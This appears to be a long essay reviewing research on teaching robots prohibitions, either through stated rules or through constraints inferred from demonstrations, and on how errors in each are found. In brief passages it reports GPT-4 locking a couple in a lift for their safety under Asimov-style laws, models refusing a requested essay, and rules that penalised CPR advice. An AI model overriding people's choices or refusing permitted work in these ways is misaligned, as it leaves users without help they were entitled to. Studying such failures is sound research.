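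*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) criticises CoCoRL because a learner that can only combine past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. This criticism fits the grid tests, where the features recorded every action in every cell. In those tests, the best permitted policy was always one of the demonstrated policies, so the imitator did equally well. The criticism applies less to the driving tests, because the four features did not record the route.

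### Learning one constraint from many tasks

Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of different tasks to find out what the expert is free to do. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is serving food or washing up, so demonstrations of both tasks are evidence about the same constraint. In the carpet example, a demonstration of fetching a book from the study would show that the study is allowed and correct the false ban inferred from the kitchen runs.

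Their method requires the reward for each task. Like single-task methods, it alternates between training policies and revising the constraint, but each revision uses all the tasks at once. It looks for a constraint that no expert breaks but that the current policies break as much as possible.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as a violation. The ten tasks had different starting points and goals. When their method learned from the demonstrations for one task, it inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then taking their average or maximum didn't work either. When the method learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it recovered most of the maze.

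Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible if there are as many optimal experts as combinations of states and actions, the constraint limits each expert, and no expert is a mixture of the others. Meeting these conditions on a 13-by-13 grid with four possible moves would take 676 experts.

A robot may not need to learn the exact constraint, because it will never need to visit many states. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, Kim and colleagues can guarantee good average safety and performance with fewer demonstrations. The number of training tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but halving the permitted error requires four times as many tasks. The guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't rule out a serious violation on an unusual task.

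### When the physical rules change

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference can learn a larger set of states than the forbidden ones. In the paper's example, a driver in a forest wants to avoid hitting trees, but a car moving fast enough and close enough to a tree will hit it whatever the driver does. The *backward reachable tube* is the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, including the failure states themselves.

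Every path from inside the tube leads to a collision, so a driver who never hits a tree must always stay out of the tube, and staying out is enough to avoid the trees. The two aims therefore have the same best policies, and safe demonstrations can't show which aim the driver had. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of constraint inference recovers the tube.

The tube depends on how well the robot can brake. A household robot moving at speed v and slowing at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 1 metre per second, it needs half a metre if it brakes at 1 m/s², but 2 metres if floor polish reduces its braking to 0.25 m/s². A constraint learned on the old floor would let the robot travel at 1 metre per second when it is one metre from the carpet, even though it could no longer stop in time. A robot that plans its whole route with a correct model of the new floor would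 still stay off the carpet, because the learned tube includes the carpet. But a robot that starts to brake only at the edge of the learned tube would slide onto it. If the robot had better brakes, the learned tube would be larger than necessary.

The sentence "Keep off the carpet" means the same on both floors, but the robot has to work out the braking distance each time. The learned tube already accounts for braking distance, which is an advantage as long as the floor stays the same.

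Inferred rewards are also sensitive to such changes. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study a learner that knows the constraints and infers the reward. Under their assumptions, every reward that fits the demonstrations will still lead to the right behaviour under slightly different physical rules and any other constraint only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to adding the same constant everywhere. Demonstrations often don't determine the reward this closely. For example, a bonus for approaching the kitchen doesn't affect the best route in the original house if a later penalty cancels it, but under new physical rules the two amounts may no longer cancel.

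A limit on how often an option may be chosen creates further ambiguity. One of their examples could again be a choice between two lifts, with the fast lift worth 2 points more than the slow one. The expert chooses better options more often but not always, and would take the fast lift on 88% of trips, but a rule limits this to 75%. A learner that doesn't account for the rule would conclude that the fast lift is worth only 1.1 points more. If somebody then abolished the rule, the learner would still take the fast lift on only 75% of trips.

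Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the learner can sometimes determine the reward exactly if the reward depends on only a few known features. Another remedy is to watch the expert under several sets of physical rules. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that chooses the rules under which the next demonstration should be most informative. It needs far fewer demonstrations than a learner that doesn't choose the rules. The inferred reward also transfers to rules outside the available options, but with an error that depends on what the demonstrations did not cover. The study covers only small environments with a finite number of states, and only rewards that are weighted sums of features.

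*ConTraIRL* (2026) tests whether an inferred reward carries over to new combinations of physical rules and goals in four simulated robots. The learner receives a few expert states from each new combination, so the transfer still takes some new teaching. The paper doesn't compare its method with constraint inference, so the evidence that constraints transfer more safely than rewards comes mainly from comparisons with older reward methods.

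### New objects

A learned constraint can apply to a new object if it concerns a property that the object shares with the old ones. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, had a simulated robot carry a bar on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. Their method infers one overall reward from the demonstrations, then attributes as much of the expert's behaviour as possible to the task, using features that people have marked as relevant to the task, such as the positions of the tray and the goal. It treats the rest as the constraint.

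The researchers used the constraint learned from 32 demonstrations with the bar to train new policies for other objects. The robot reached the goal without a violation in up to 89.1% of attempts. The success rates of three other methods, including the neural-network method from the example of the lion and the two bridges, fell sharply with the new objects, although the three had performed about equally well on trips like those in the demonstrations. This may be because the constraints they inferred still correlated strongly with the reward for the task in a separate test, whereas the correlation for the new method was close to zero. A real robot arm that had learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar also carried a T-shaped object without tipping it far.

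Jang and colleagues also had a robot wipe curved surfaces while keeping the contact force above a minimum. The learned constraint carried over to surfaces with new curves, so a force limit, which is hard to put into words, can transfer too.

*ILCL* (2025) applies a similar idea to prohibitions that depend on the order of events. It infers a temporal logic formula from demonstrations and uses it to train policies in new environments. In one test, the robot must put a peg into a hole that the researchers have tilted by 45 or 90 degrees. A formula about contact and sequence can still apply after such a change, whereas a list of forbidden positions would not.

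### How far a word reaches

The best argument for stating a prohibition in a sentence is that its words already apply to things neither the owner nor the robot has seen. "Carpet" covers the carpet in the next house, whatever its colour and wherever it lies. The owner has also told the robot which property matters, so it doesn't have to work out whether the prohibition was really about the middle of the room or the area next to the sofa. The HazardWorld agents generalised in this way to some extent when they followed new sentences on new maps.

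But the robot can apply a word only to things it has learned to recognise as examples of it. Lava in a new position on a new map is easier to handle than a floor covering that never appeared in training. A score like the camera one, which mostly responded to the look of a racetrack, may work in the original environment and fail on a different track. Similarly, a robot that has learned "carpet" from pictures of plain grey carpets may not recognise a patterned one. It could still repeat the rule correctly, so it would seem to its owner to know it.

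The rug is also a borderline case of the kind Hart described, which better recognition can't settle. If the owner made the rule because long fibres jam the robot's wheels, a shaggy rug should count and a flat one shouldn't. An inferred constraint could classify both correctly if the robot can measure fibre length and the demonstrations happened to distinguish long fibres from short ones, for example by including a path across a flat mat. The owner could get the same result with a sentence about long fibres, but would first have to work out that they were the reason for the rule.

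## The errors each way of teaching invites

Whether an owner tells a robot "Keep off the carpet" or steers it through the kitchen, the robot hasn't been taught what to do about the sofa, the study or the cat. It has to decide how to treat everything the teaching left out, and many of its errors come from those decisions.

### What silence means

People usually assume that a list of prohibitions is complete and that anything missing from it is allowed. A set of demonstrations doesn't support the same assumption. If a robot's owner never took it into the study, the room may be off limits, it may have been useless for the task, or the owner may not have thought about it.

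In research on moral learning, a *closure principle* is an assumption that settles all unmentioned cases at once. *Natural liberty* allows anything that nobody has forbidden, while *residual prohibition* forbids anything that nobody has allowed. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, had 80 adults read about a farm with four coloured barns, where mice follow a book containing only two rules. Half read that mice may visit the red and yellow barns, and half read that they must not. Everybody then rated from 1 to 6 how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn. The average rating was 1.9 after two permissions and 5.7 after two prohibitions.

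This design comes from the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus, whose first results were less clear-cut. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) reports two experiments, with 114 and 49 people, in which those who learned prohibitions leaned towards liberty, while the answers of those who learned permissions didn't differ reliably from chance. In another experiment, with 93 people, the two groups differed sharply. People who learned one rule of each kind answered much more like the prohibition group. *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) reports the same bias towards liberty after mixed rules, but also that people are less inclined to assume liberty when the unmentioned act could do harm.

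Nichols and Gaus explain the pattern by learners' assumption that the teacher knows the rules and passes on the most informative ones. A ban on the green barn, if there were one, would then have been among the stated prohibitions. Some participants gave this reason. But the reasoning only works if the teacher meant to give a complete list. Stegall and colleagues' participants knew that the book had only two rules, whereas an owner who drives a robot through the kitchen hasn't tried to show it every permitted room.

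Positive instructions are harder to interpret. When Stegall and colleagues told 40 other adults that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns, the average rating for the green barn was 4.0, not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5. An owner who says "Go through the kitchen" may therefore leave even a human listener unsure whether they may enter the study.

Researchers who infer constraints from demonstrations often start from residual prohibition, the assumption that whatever the expert didn't do is forbidden. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a standard set of tests for such methods, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) consider it reasonable to infer that places no expert visited must be unsafe. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) describe an idealised procedure that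 eventually rules out all behaviour except the expert's.

### Showing breaches and showing compliance

Parents often teach a rule by pointing out when somebody breaks it. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied how far people extend a rule learned this way. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, the examples described someone whose action caused a certain outcome. People extended the rule to similar acts with other outcomes, but they counted failing to prevent an outcome as a violation only if the examples had included such omissions. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, add that people inferred the narrower rule, which covers only acts, from a single example of an intentional act.

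Nichols and colleagues attribute this to the *size principle*: among the hypotheses that fit all the examples, the smallest is the likeliest. If n examples come at random from the |h| cases that a hypothesis h covers, their probability is

$$P(\text{examples}\mid h)=\frac{1}{|h|^{n}} .$$

*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) gives an example using dice. A friend picks a die with six to ten sides and rolls it twelve times, getting a number below six each time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the rolls are (10/6)¹² ≈ 460 times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

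The size principle leads to opposite errors depending on what the teacher shows. A learner who sees breaches prefers a small forbidden set, because the examples come from that set, and so tends to infer a constraint that is too narrow. Examples of compliance come from the permitted set, so the learner prefers that set to be small and tends to infer a constraint that is too broad, as in the 8 to 1 preference for banning the study along with the carpet.

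A narrow reading is an error only if the teacher meant more. An owner who scolds a robot for spilling coffee on the carpet would probably also mind if it let a vase tip over. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and unwashed dishes. *Learning social rules* objects that a moral rule shouldn't depend on which examples somebody happened to see, since a person who asks what the rule is for can extend it to new cases. Ayars and Nichols found that people who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely than people who had learned only one to read a new rule in the same way.

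### Errors in stated prohibitions

Someone writing a rule can overlook a case. The rule is then too narrow if they would have forbidden that case, or too broad if they would have made an exception for it. Gaus and Nichols recall a cricket match between Australia and New Zealand in February 1981. New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie, which meant hitting it out of the field without a bounce. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made such a hit impossible. Officials held that the rules allowed this, but the outcry eventually drew in Australia's prime minister. A robot could follow "Keep off the carpet" just as literally by staying on the floorboards while pushing a leaking bin bag across the carpet.

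A prohibition's wording can cover too much or too little even when its meaning is clear, so this error is separate from open texture. A parent might tell a household robot "Never touch the knives" because a toddler is nearby. This rule is too broad because it also forbids moving a knife out of the toddler's reach, and too narrow because it still allows the robot to handle scissors.

Rule-makers often replace what they care about with something they can measure. The highway tests of Liu and colleagues use two such rules: a car must not exceed 40 metres per second, and it must stay at least 20 metres from other cars. At top speed, a car covers 20 metres in half a second, so the distance rule lets it follow much too closely. In a traffic jam at 2 metres per second, covering the same gap takes ten seconds, so the rule forbids following distances that would be safe. The 2024 survey of constraint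 inference by Liu and colleagues describes merging onto a highway as a case where the right distance depends on speed, traffic and weather. A single minimum distance will therefore usually be too short in some conditions and too long in others.

The robot may also not know what a phrase refers to. If a house has two carpets and the robot picks the wrong one, its constraint is too broad, because it rules out a carpet the robot may cross, and too narrow, because it permits the carpet the robot should avoid. The instruction can also leave unclear who must obey it. If the household owns a robot vacuum cleaner, "Keep off the carpet" doesn't specify whether the first robot may send the vacuum across.

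A programmer can translate a clear prohibition, such as "stay off the carpet", into the wrong cost function. If the program checks only the position of the robot's centre, the constraint is too narrow, and almost half of the robot can be over the carpet without penalty. Marking a round carpet with the smallest square that encloses it makes the constraint too broad, since about a fifth of the forbidden area is then bare floor.

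### Errors in inferred prohibitions

If the learner mistakes a demonstrator's habit or inability for a prohibition, the constraint it learns will be too broad. For example, if the signal from the owner's remote control doesn't reach the study, the recordings will make the study look off limits.

The recordings contain hardly any evidence of a ban on something that nobody was tempted to do, as with the balcony. A learner that adds a ban only when the evidence for it is strong will infer too narrow a constraint and permit the balcony, while a learner that forbids everything undemonstrated will get this case right by luck. Existing tests are a poor guide to how well learners infer such bans. Liu and colleagues chose the limits in their benchmark so that an agent that didn't know about them would tend to break them to earn more reward. In one test, a pendulum earns more reward on the left, and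 the hidden constraint forbids it to go too far left. This is a sensible way to test constraint inference, but it leaves out the prohibitions that demonstrations convey worst.

A coincidence in the demonstrations can teach the robot to avoid the wrong thing. If the dog was asleep on the carpet in every recording, the robot may learn to avoid the dog instead of the carpet. That ban is too narrow, because the robot will drive over the carpet when the dog is out, and also too broad, because the robot will refuse to enter the kitchen when the dog is eating there.

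### A wrong model of the expert

The learner may also be wrong about what the expert wants. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the usual assumption that the reward is known. Gaurav and colleagues also assume this, because it is hard to tell whether somebody is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. In the exponential model of how experts choose, a reward of minus infinity for stepping on the carpet gives every trajectory the same probability as a ban on the carpet, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two.

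The living room shows how sensitive the inference is to a wrong reward. Suppose the owner likes to pass through the kitchen to check on the soup, and would walk b extra steps to do so. With β = 1 and the balcony left out, the correct factor by which one kitchen run favours a ban on the carpet is

$$1+\frac{e^{2}}{e^{b}+1} .$$

A robot that doesn't know about the soup sets b to 0 and gets 4.7 for every run. The table shows the factors after three kitchen runs for this mistake and two others.

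| What the robot assumes | What is true | Factor the robot computes | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of steps matters | The same | 103 | 103 |
| Only the number of steps matters | The soup is worth 2 steps | 103 | 6.7 |
| Only the number of steps matters | The soup is worth 4 steps | 103 | 1.5 |
| A step on the carpet costs double | Every step costs the same | 1.2 | 103 |
| β = 1 | β = 0.5 | 103 | 13 |

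A robot that overestimates what the owner gave up by avoiding the carpet is too quick to infer a ban, and its constraint tends to be too broad. The robot in the fourth row wrongly believes the owner had little reason to cross the carpet anyway, so it learns almost nothing from the detour. In the last row, the robot overestimates the owner's rationality. An owner with a β of 0.5 often takes longer routes for no particular reason, so a detour is weaker evidence than the robot believes.

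More demonstrations make such errors worse because the factors multiply. If the soup is worth four steps, ten kitchen runs justify a factor of only 3.5, but the robot calculates a factor of more than five million. The extra runs make the robot more confident but no more accurate, and nothing in the calculation reveals that the assumed reward is wrong.

The damage depends on which part of the reward is wrong. If the robot underestimates how much the owner wants to reach the goal, its choice of route doesn't change, because every route ends at the goal and earns the same reward for reaching it.

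### Experts who sometimes break the rule

One careless step on the carpet is enough to make the constraint too narrow under the basic maximum likelihood method, but a learner that allows for slips is far less fragile. Suppose the robot assumes that an owner who respects a carpet ban still crosses the carpet in 5% of runs. Ten runs, one of them over the carpet, then favour the ban by

$$\frac{0.05}{0.787}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.213}\right)^{9}\approx 44{,}000 ,$$

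where 0.787 and 0.213 are the probabilities that an owner under no ban would cross the carpet or go round it. The one crossing counts heavily against the ban, but the nine detours outweigh it. Somebody still has to choose the 5%.

Liu and colleagues tested four neural-network methods and found that agents trained with them often broke the constraint, even when every demonstration respected it. The table shows the percentage of test runs with a violation on five simulated control tasks.

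| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood network | 40 | 0 | 73 | 19 | 88 |
| Classifier separating expert runs from agent runs | 47 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 84 |
| Imitation method with very large penalties | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 42 |
| Distribution over possible constraints | 0 | 2 | 39 | 7 | 59 |

Liu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, estimates a range of plausible constraints and requires the agent to satisfy all those it samples, which makes the agent more cautious.

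The researchers then made the expert take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a breach. As this share rose, the trained agents broke the constraint more often and earned less reward before doing so. The classifier and the imitation method were affected most and the maximum likelihood network least, though its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. Random breaches are probably a mild test, because real people tend to break a rule when they gain from it, for example by cutting across the carpet when they are late. Obeying the rule on those occasions would have been the best evidence for a ban.

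Randomness in the environment can have the opposite effect. When Liu and colleagues instead added moderate noise to the robots' movements, two of the methods learned stricter constraints, and their agents committed fewer violations.

Gaurav and colleagues handle imperfect experts by learning a *soft constraint*, which limits the average cost across runs rather than the cost of each run. This suits noisy sensors and settings where some risk of a breach is unavoidable. But when a prohibition is strict, a soft constraint can permit the expert's lapses. Their method raises the cost of what other policies do as long as the expert's average cost stays within a fixed limit. If the owner crosses the carpet in one run out of ten, the cost of a crossing can rise to at most ten times that limit. A robot that obeys the learned constraint may then also cross in one run out of ten, and it will do so because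 crossing is quicker.

A breach can be useful evidence if somebody labels it as one. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, have a person sort recorded runs into groups such as good, bad and very bad. A standard preference model learns from such rankings that one run is better than another, but it does not capture how much better. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore add a margin m, which is larger for groups that are further apart in quality:

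$$P(\tau_i\text{ is better than }\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}}{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}+e^{\beta\bar R_j}} .$$

Here R̄ is a run's average reward per step, including penalties for breaches. Subtracting m from the better run's score means the learner has to place the two runs further apart to explain the same ranking. In one test, a point moves across a plane with two forbidden regions, whose true penalties are 10 and 100. The method is designed to recover this difference in severity.

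The robot would also learn more from a single run over the balcony labeled "very bad" than from hundreds of runs that avoid the balcony. But somebody has to commit or simulate the breach, and the method treats constraints as penalties, so a large enough gain can outweigh them.

### Whether either way fails more safely

The argument for demonstrations is that a learner who stays close to what the expert did will mostly err by doing too little. A robot that avoids the study unnecessarily is a nuisance, but far less harmful than one that thinks it may wash the cat in the washing machine. Someone who states prohibitions in language has to foresee every such disaster if the learner assumes that anything not prohibited is allowed.

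This caution can reduce performance. In Liu and colleagues' highway tests, the imitation method with very large penalties had the lowest violation rates, at 14% for the speed limit and 19% for the distance rule, but also by far the lowest rewards. A broad constraint can also fail to prevent harm. If a car's training demonstrations never show an expert stopping on the hard shoulder, the car may learn to treat stopping there as forbidden and stay in its lane with a failing engine.

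Stated prohibitions can cover grave acts that no expert is ever tempted to commit. They also tend to get the plain cases right. A learner who misunderstands "carpet" is more likely to be wrong about a rug or a fringe than about the middle of the carpet. A constraint inferred from demonstrations can get even the plain cases wrong if the learner is mistaken about what the expert wanted. On the pendulum task, agents trained with the imitation method broke the hidden constraint in every test run.

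The safety of demonstrations comes mostly from residual prohibition, the rule that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden. An owner can also put this rule into words by saying, "Go only into the kitchen and the hall." Participants in Stegall and colleagues' study read permissions this way. A demonstration learner loses much of its safety when engineers make it more useful by penalizing it for every ban it adds. It then drops the bans with the least evidence first, including bans on grave acts that nobody was tempted to commit. Gaus and Nichols defend liberty as the better default for human societies because people constantly meet new situations and need to explore them. A household robot also meets new things, and an owner who has to approve each one will soon give up.

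The better default depends on what is at stake. Let q be the probability that the owner would forbid an act that the teaching left out, H the harm if the robot does it anyway, and B the benefit if the owner would have allowed it. The robot does better on average by going ahead only if

$$(1-q)\,B>q\,H .$$

If q is 1%, the act is worth doing as long as the possible harm is less than 99 times the benefit. Fetching a book from a room no one mentioned usually passes this test, but starting the washing machine with the cat inside never does. Participants in Nichols and Gaus's experiments were similarly less willing to assume an act was allowed if it could cause harm. A robot can make this distinction only if it can estimate the harm, and neither the rule "Keep off the carpet" nor a demonstrated run through the kitchen teaches it to do that.

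## How mistakes are found and corrected

An owner who has written "Keep off the carpet" can read the sentence again or show it to a neighbour. Nobody can read a constraint inferred from kitchen runs in this way if it consists of thousands of numbers in a neural network. This is the usual argument that written prohibitions are easier to check, and it is sound as far as it goes. But checking a written prohibition means answering three questions, and reading helps only with the first:

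1. Does the wording match what the owner meant?
2. Does the robot ground the words as the owner would?
3. Does the robot obey?

An owner who also wanted to protect the rug can read the sentence and notice that it leaves out the rug. But reading it won't reveal that the robot mistakes patterned carpet for tiles, or that it recognises the carpet and cuts across the corner anyway. The owner can find those faults only by examining what the robot does.

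### Reading the rules

A written prohibition becomes hard to check once it has several parts. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults sets of rules, written in signal temporal logic, for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to judge whether every plan that satisfied the rules would win the game. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so approving all of them would have been slightly more accurate.

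Participants tended to approve the rule sets. They recognised most of the valid ones, but when the rules permitted a losing plan, they missed this more often than not. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 earlier papers that called such rules interpretable and found that none had tested this on people.

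The English versions closely followed formulas, and judging every possible plan is harder than judging whether one sentence says what its author meant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would misread "Keep off the carpet". Its task is closer to that of an owner who has written thirty household rules with exceptions and wants to know what they allow together.

Language models can be too lenient as well. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote formal specifications for programming problems and then judged whether they were correct. Concrete test cases had exposed errors in 191 of the 527 specifications, and the model approved 49 of these. Similarly, an owner may learn more by asking whether the robot is allowed to cross the doormat than by rereading the rule.

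### Stress-testing a written specification

A rule can sound reasonable and still lead to behaviour its author would reject. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to play a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a deadly virus was spreading and a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

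He et al. also had five language models judge whether replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an early constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Stronger models might agree more often, but disagreement helps identify rules that need attention.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement to search for faults in much longer specifications. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's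 board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

This produced more than 410,000 requests, of which the researchers identified 300,000 as sufficiently different from one another. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. If r_i^v is the score of model i for value v, the disagreement on a request x is

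$$D(x)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\operatorname{std}\big(r_1^{v},\dots,r_{12}^{v}\big),$$

where std is the standard deviation. More than 70,000 requests produced strong disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues examined five OpenAI models, all meant to follow the company's Model Spec, to link disagreement between models to faults in the text. Three judge models read the whole document and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, but on 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If five models give very different answers and none complies, there may be no compliant answer. For example, some requests for risky information could also come from legitimate researchers. Answering them broke the safety rules, while refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

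Disagreement among models doesn't reveal every conflict between written instructions. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they were supposed to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Because they all refused, comparing their answers didn't reveal the conflict between that instruction and the requirement to be factually accurate.

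Zhang and colleagues report thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities. The number depends heavily on the judges, and pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. If one judge's objection is enough to count an answer as a failure, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The requests were also designed to create conflicts, so these rates don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

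The judges' disagreements were also informative, because most came from different readings of the same principle. One answer outlined a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as a parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 found nothing false in it, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omission broke the rule on factual accuracy.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their developer's published rules, using the developer's own models as judges. On prompts chosen to include both easy and hard cases, compliance was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. These models are now outdated, but one of the failures shows that such a test can also reveal a badly worded rule. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR. Those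 answers could have saved a life, which was presumably the purpose of the rule.

### Checking what a robot inferred

The owner of a robot that learns from demonstrations can watch the recordings and may notice a careless step on the carpet, or that the dog was asleep there every time. But no recording shows the false ban on the study, because the robot inferred it. To find it, the owner has to plot the learned constraint, query it or test it.

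Drawing the learned constraint works well for the living room, where a floor plan with the forbidden areas shaded would show the mistake at once. It is much less useful for a robot with many joints, like the simulated Ant. Querying means asking whether the constraint permits a particular state, which helps only if the owner thinks to ask about the study. Testing means giving the robot a task that the false ban would disrupt, such as fetching a book from the study.

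A robot that passes every test may still sometimes break a prohibition. If it does so with probability p in each run, it will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. One hundred clean runs therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only breach rates above about 3%. The calculation is the same whether the robot was given the prohibition in words or through demonstrations, and the result applies only to situations like those in the tests.

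The learner can help by reporting how sure it is. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose a confidence level λ, such as 90%. The method then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It represents the safety of a run τ by φ(τ), the fraction of people who would judge it safe. Since the learner doesn't know this fraction, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible values and uses a cautious estimate φ*(τ) that satisfies

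$$P\big(\varphi(\tau)\ge \varphi^*(\tau)\big)\ge\lambda .$$

With few demonstrations, the distribution is wide and the cautious estimate is low. In a simplified version, every fraction is equally likely at first and all n demonstrations count fully in favour of the kitchen route. The estimate at 90% confidence is then 0.1^(1/(n+1)), which is 0.56 after three demonstrations and 0.90 after twenty. In the actual method, a neural network sets how much each demonstration counts. More demonstrations let the learner relax the constraint without lowering the confidence level.

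The method then finds the best policy the constraint allows. If that policy earns less reward than the user wanted, the constraint may be too strict, and the user should collect more demonstrations. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can also use this check to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations.

This check would miss the false ban on the study, because the ban would not lower the reward when the kitchen route is just as short. The confidence level reflects only the uncertainty from having too few demonstrations, so if the owner was really checking on the soup, the stated 90% could be badly wrong.

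### Turning a learned constraint into sentences

Storing a learned constraint as text also makes it easier to check. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that helps people eat. Engineers program fixed constraints, such as avoiding collisions, and the robot learns personal ones within them. A language model summarizes the user's feedback as text, for example which sauces the user likes with which food, and the robot uses this summary whenever it chooses a sauce. It stores other constraints as numbers, such as how much the user minds its arm blocking the view.

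The robot learns faster by trying the options it is least sure about, as long as they satisfy the fixed constraints. In a simulation with books, it learned that the user liked *1984*, inferred that they would probably like *Fahrenheit 451* too, and offered *The Double Helix* to find out whether they liked nonfiction. The language model's probabilities were a poor measure of its uncertainty because they were extremely high even when its predictions were wrong. Silver and colleagues therefore asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how much the user would enjoy each book. They also had it write several possible summaries of the user's taste, to keep more than one explanation under consideration.

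In an online study with 60 people and five imagined meals, participants preferred the personalised choices to the standard ones from the second meal on. They judged the robot's choices, so the study doesn't show whether users can find mistakes in the robot's descriptions. Most of the learned constraints concerned tastes. The closest thing to a prohibition was in a cleaning simulation, where the user scolded the robot for dusting the wrong surfaces. The robot kept a simple record of which surfaces it had been scolded for dusting and treated any surface it hadn't tried as allowed.

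*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives written principles from records of which of two answers somebody preferred. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each predicts the recorded choices. The principles that predict best form a short constitution that people can read and edit.

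A list of principles inferred from people's choices can expose things nobody meant to teach. In one dataset, "prefer the answer with a numbered list" matched 73% of the choices to which it applied. Findeis and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the people who made the choices were following the principle. Different lists can also explain the same choices equally well, and a short list leaves out some of the reasons behind them.

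In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the principles amount to a complete decision rule. They gave the whole list to a language model and, separately, took a majority vote of what each principle favoured. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. The language model matched about 65% of the original choices and the majority vote about 61%. Much of the decision therefore depends on how somebody weighs the principles, which the list doesn't specify.

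Single principles were also ambiguous. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with 81% when the same model judged twice. Rewriting weak principles raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78%, but barely improved agreement between different models.

How faithfully a sentence describes a system's behaviour depends partly on whether the system uses that sentence. The feeding robot uses its description to decide how to act, so correcting the description should change its choice of sauce, although the language model still has to interpret the new words. A model trained on labelled preferences doesn't use the principles that somebody later extracted from them. Deleting the principle about numbered lists wouldn't change the model until the developer relabelled the data and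 trained it again. Chua and colleagues use the phrase "natural language constraints" for numerical cost functions learned from good and bad examples. The phrase can mislead, because an owner can't read or edit these functions as sentences.

### Editing a sentence or recording another run

Written rules are quick to change if the system reads them while it works. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads a developer's policy each time it classifies a message, so a revision takes effect immediately. A conventional classifier infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires retraining it. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

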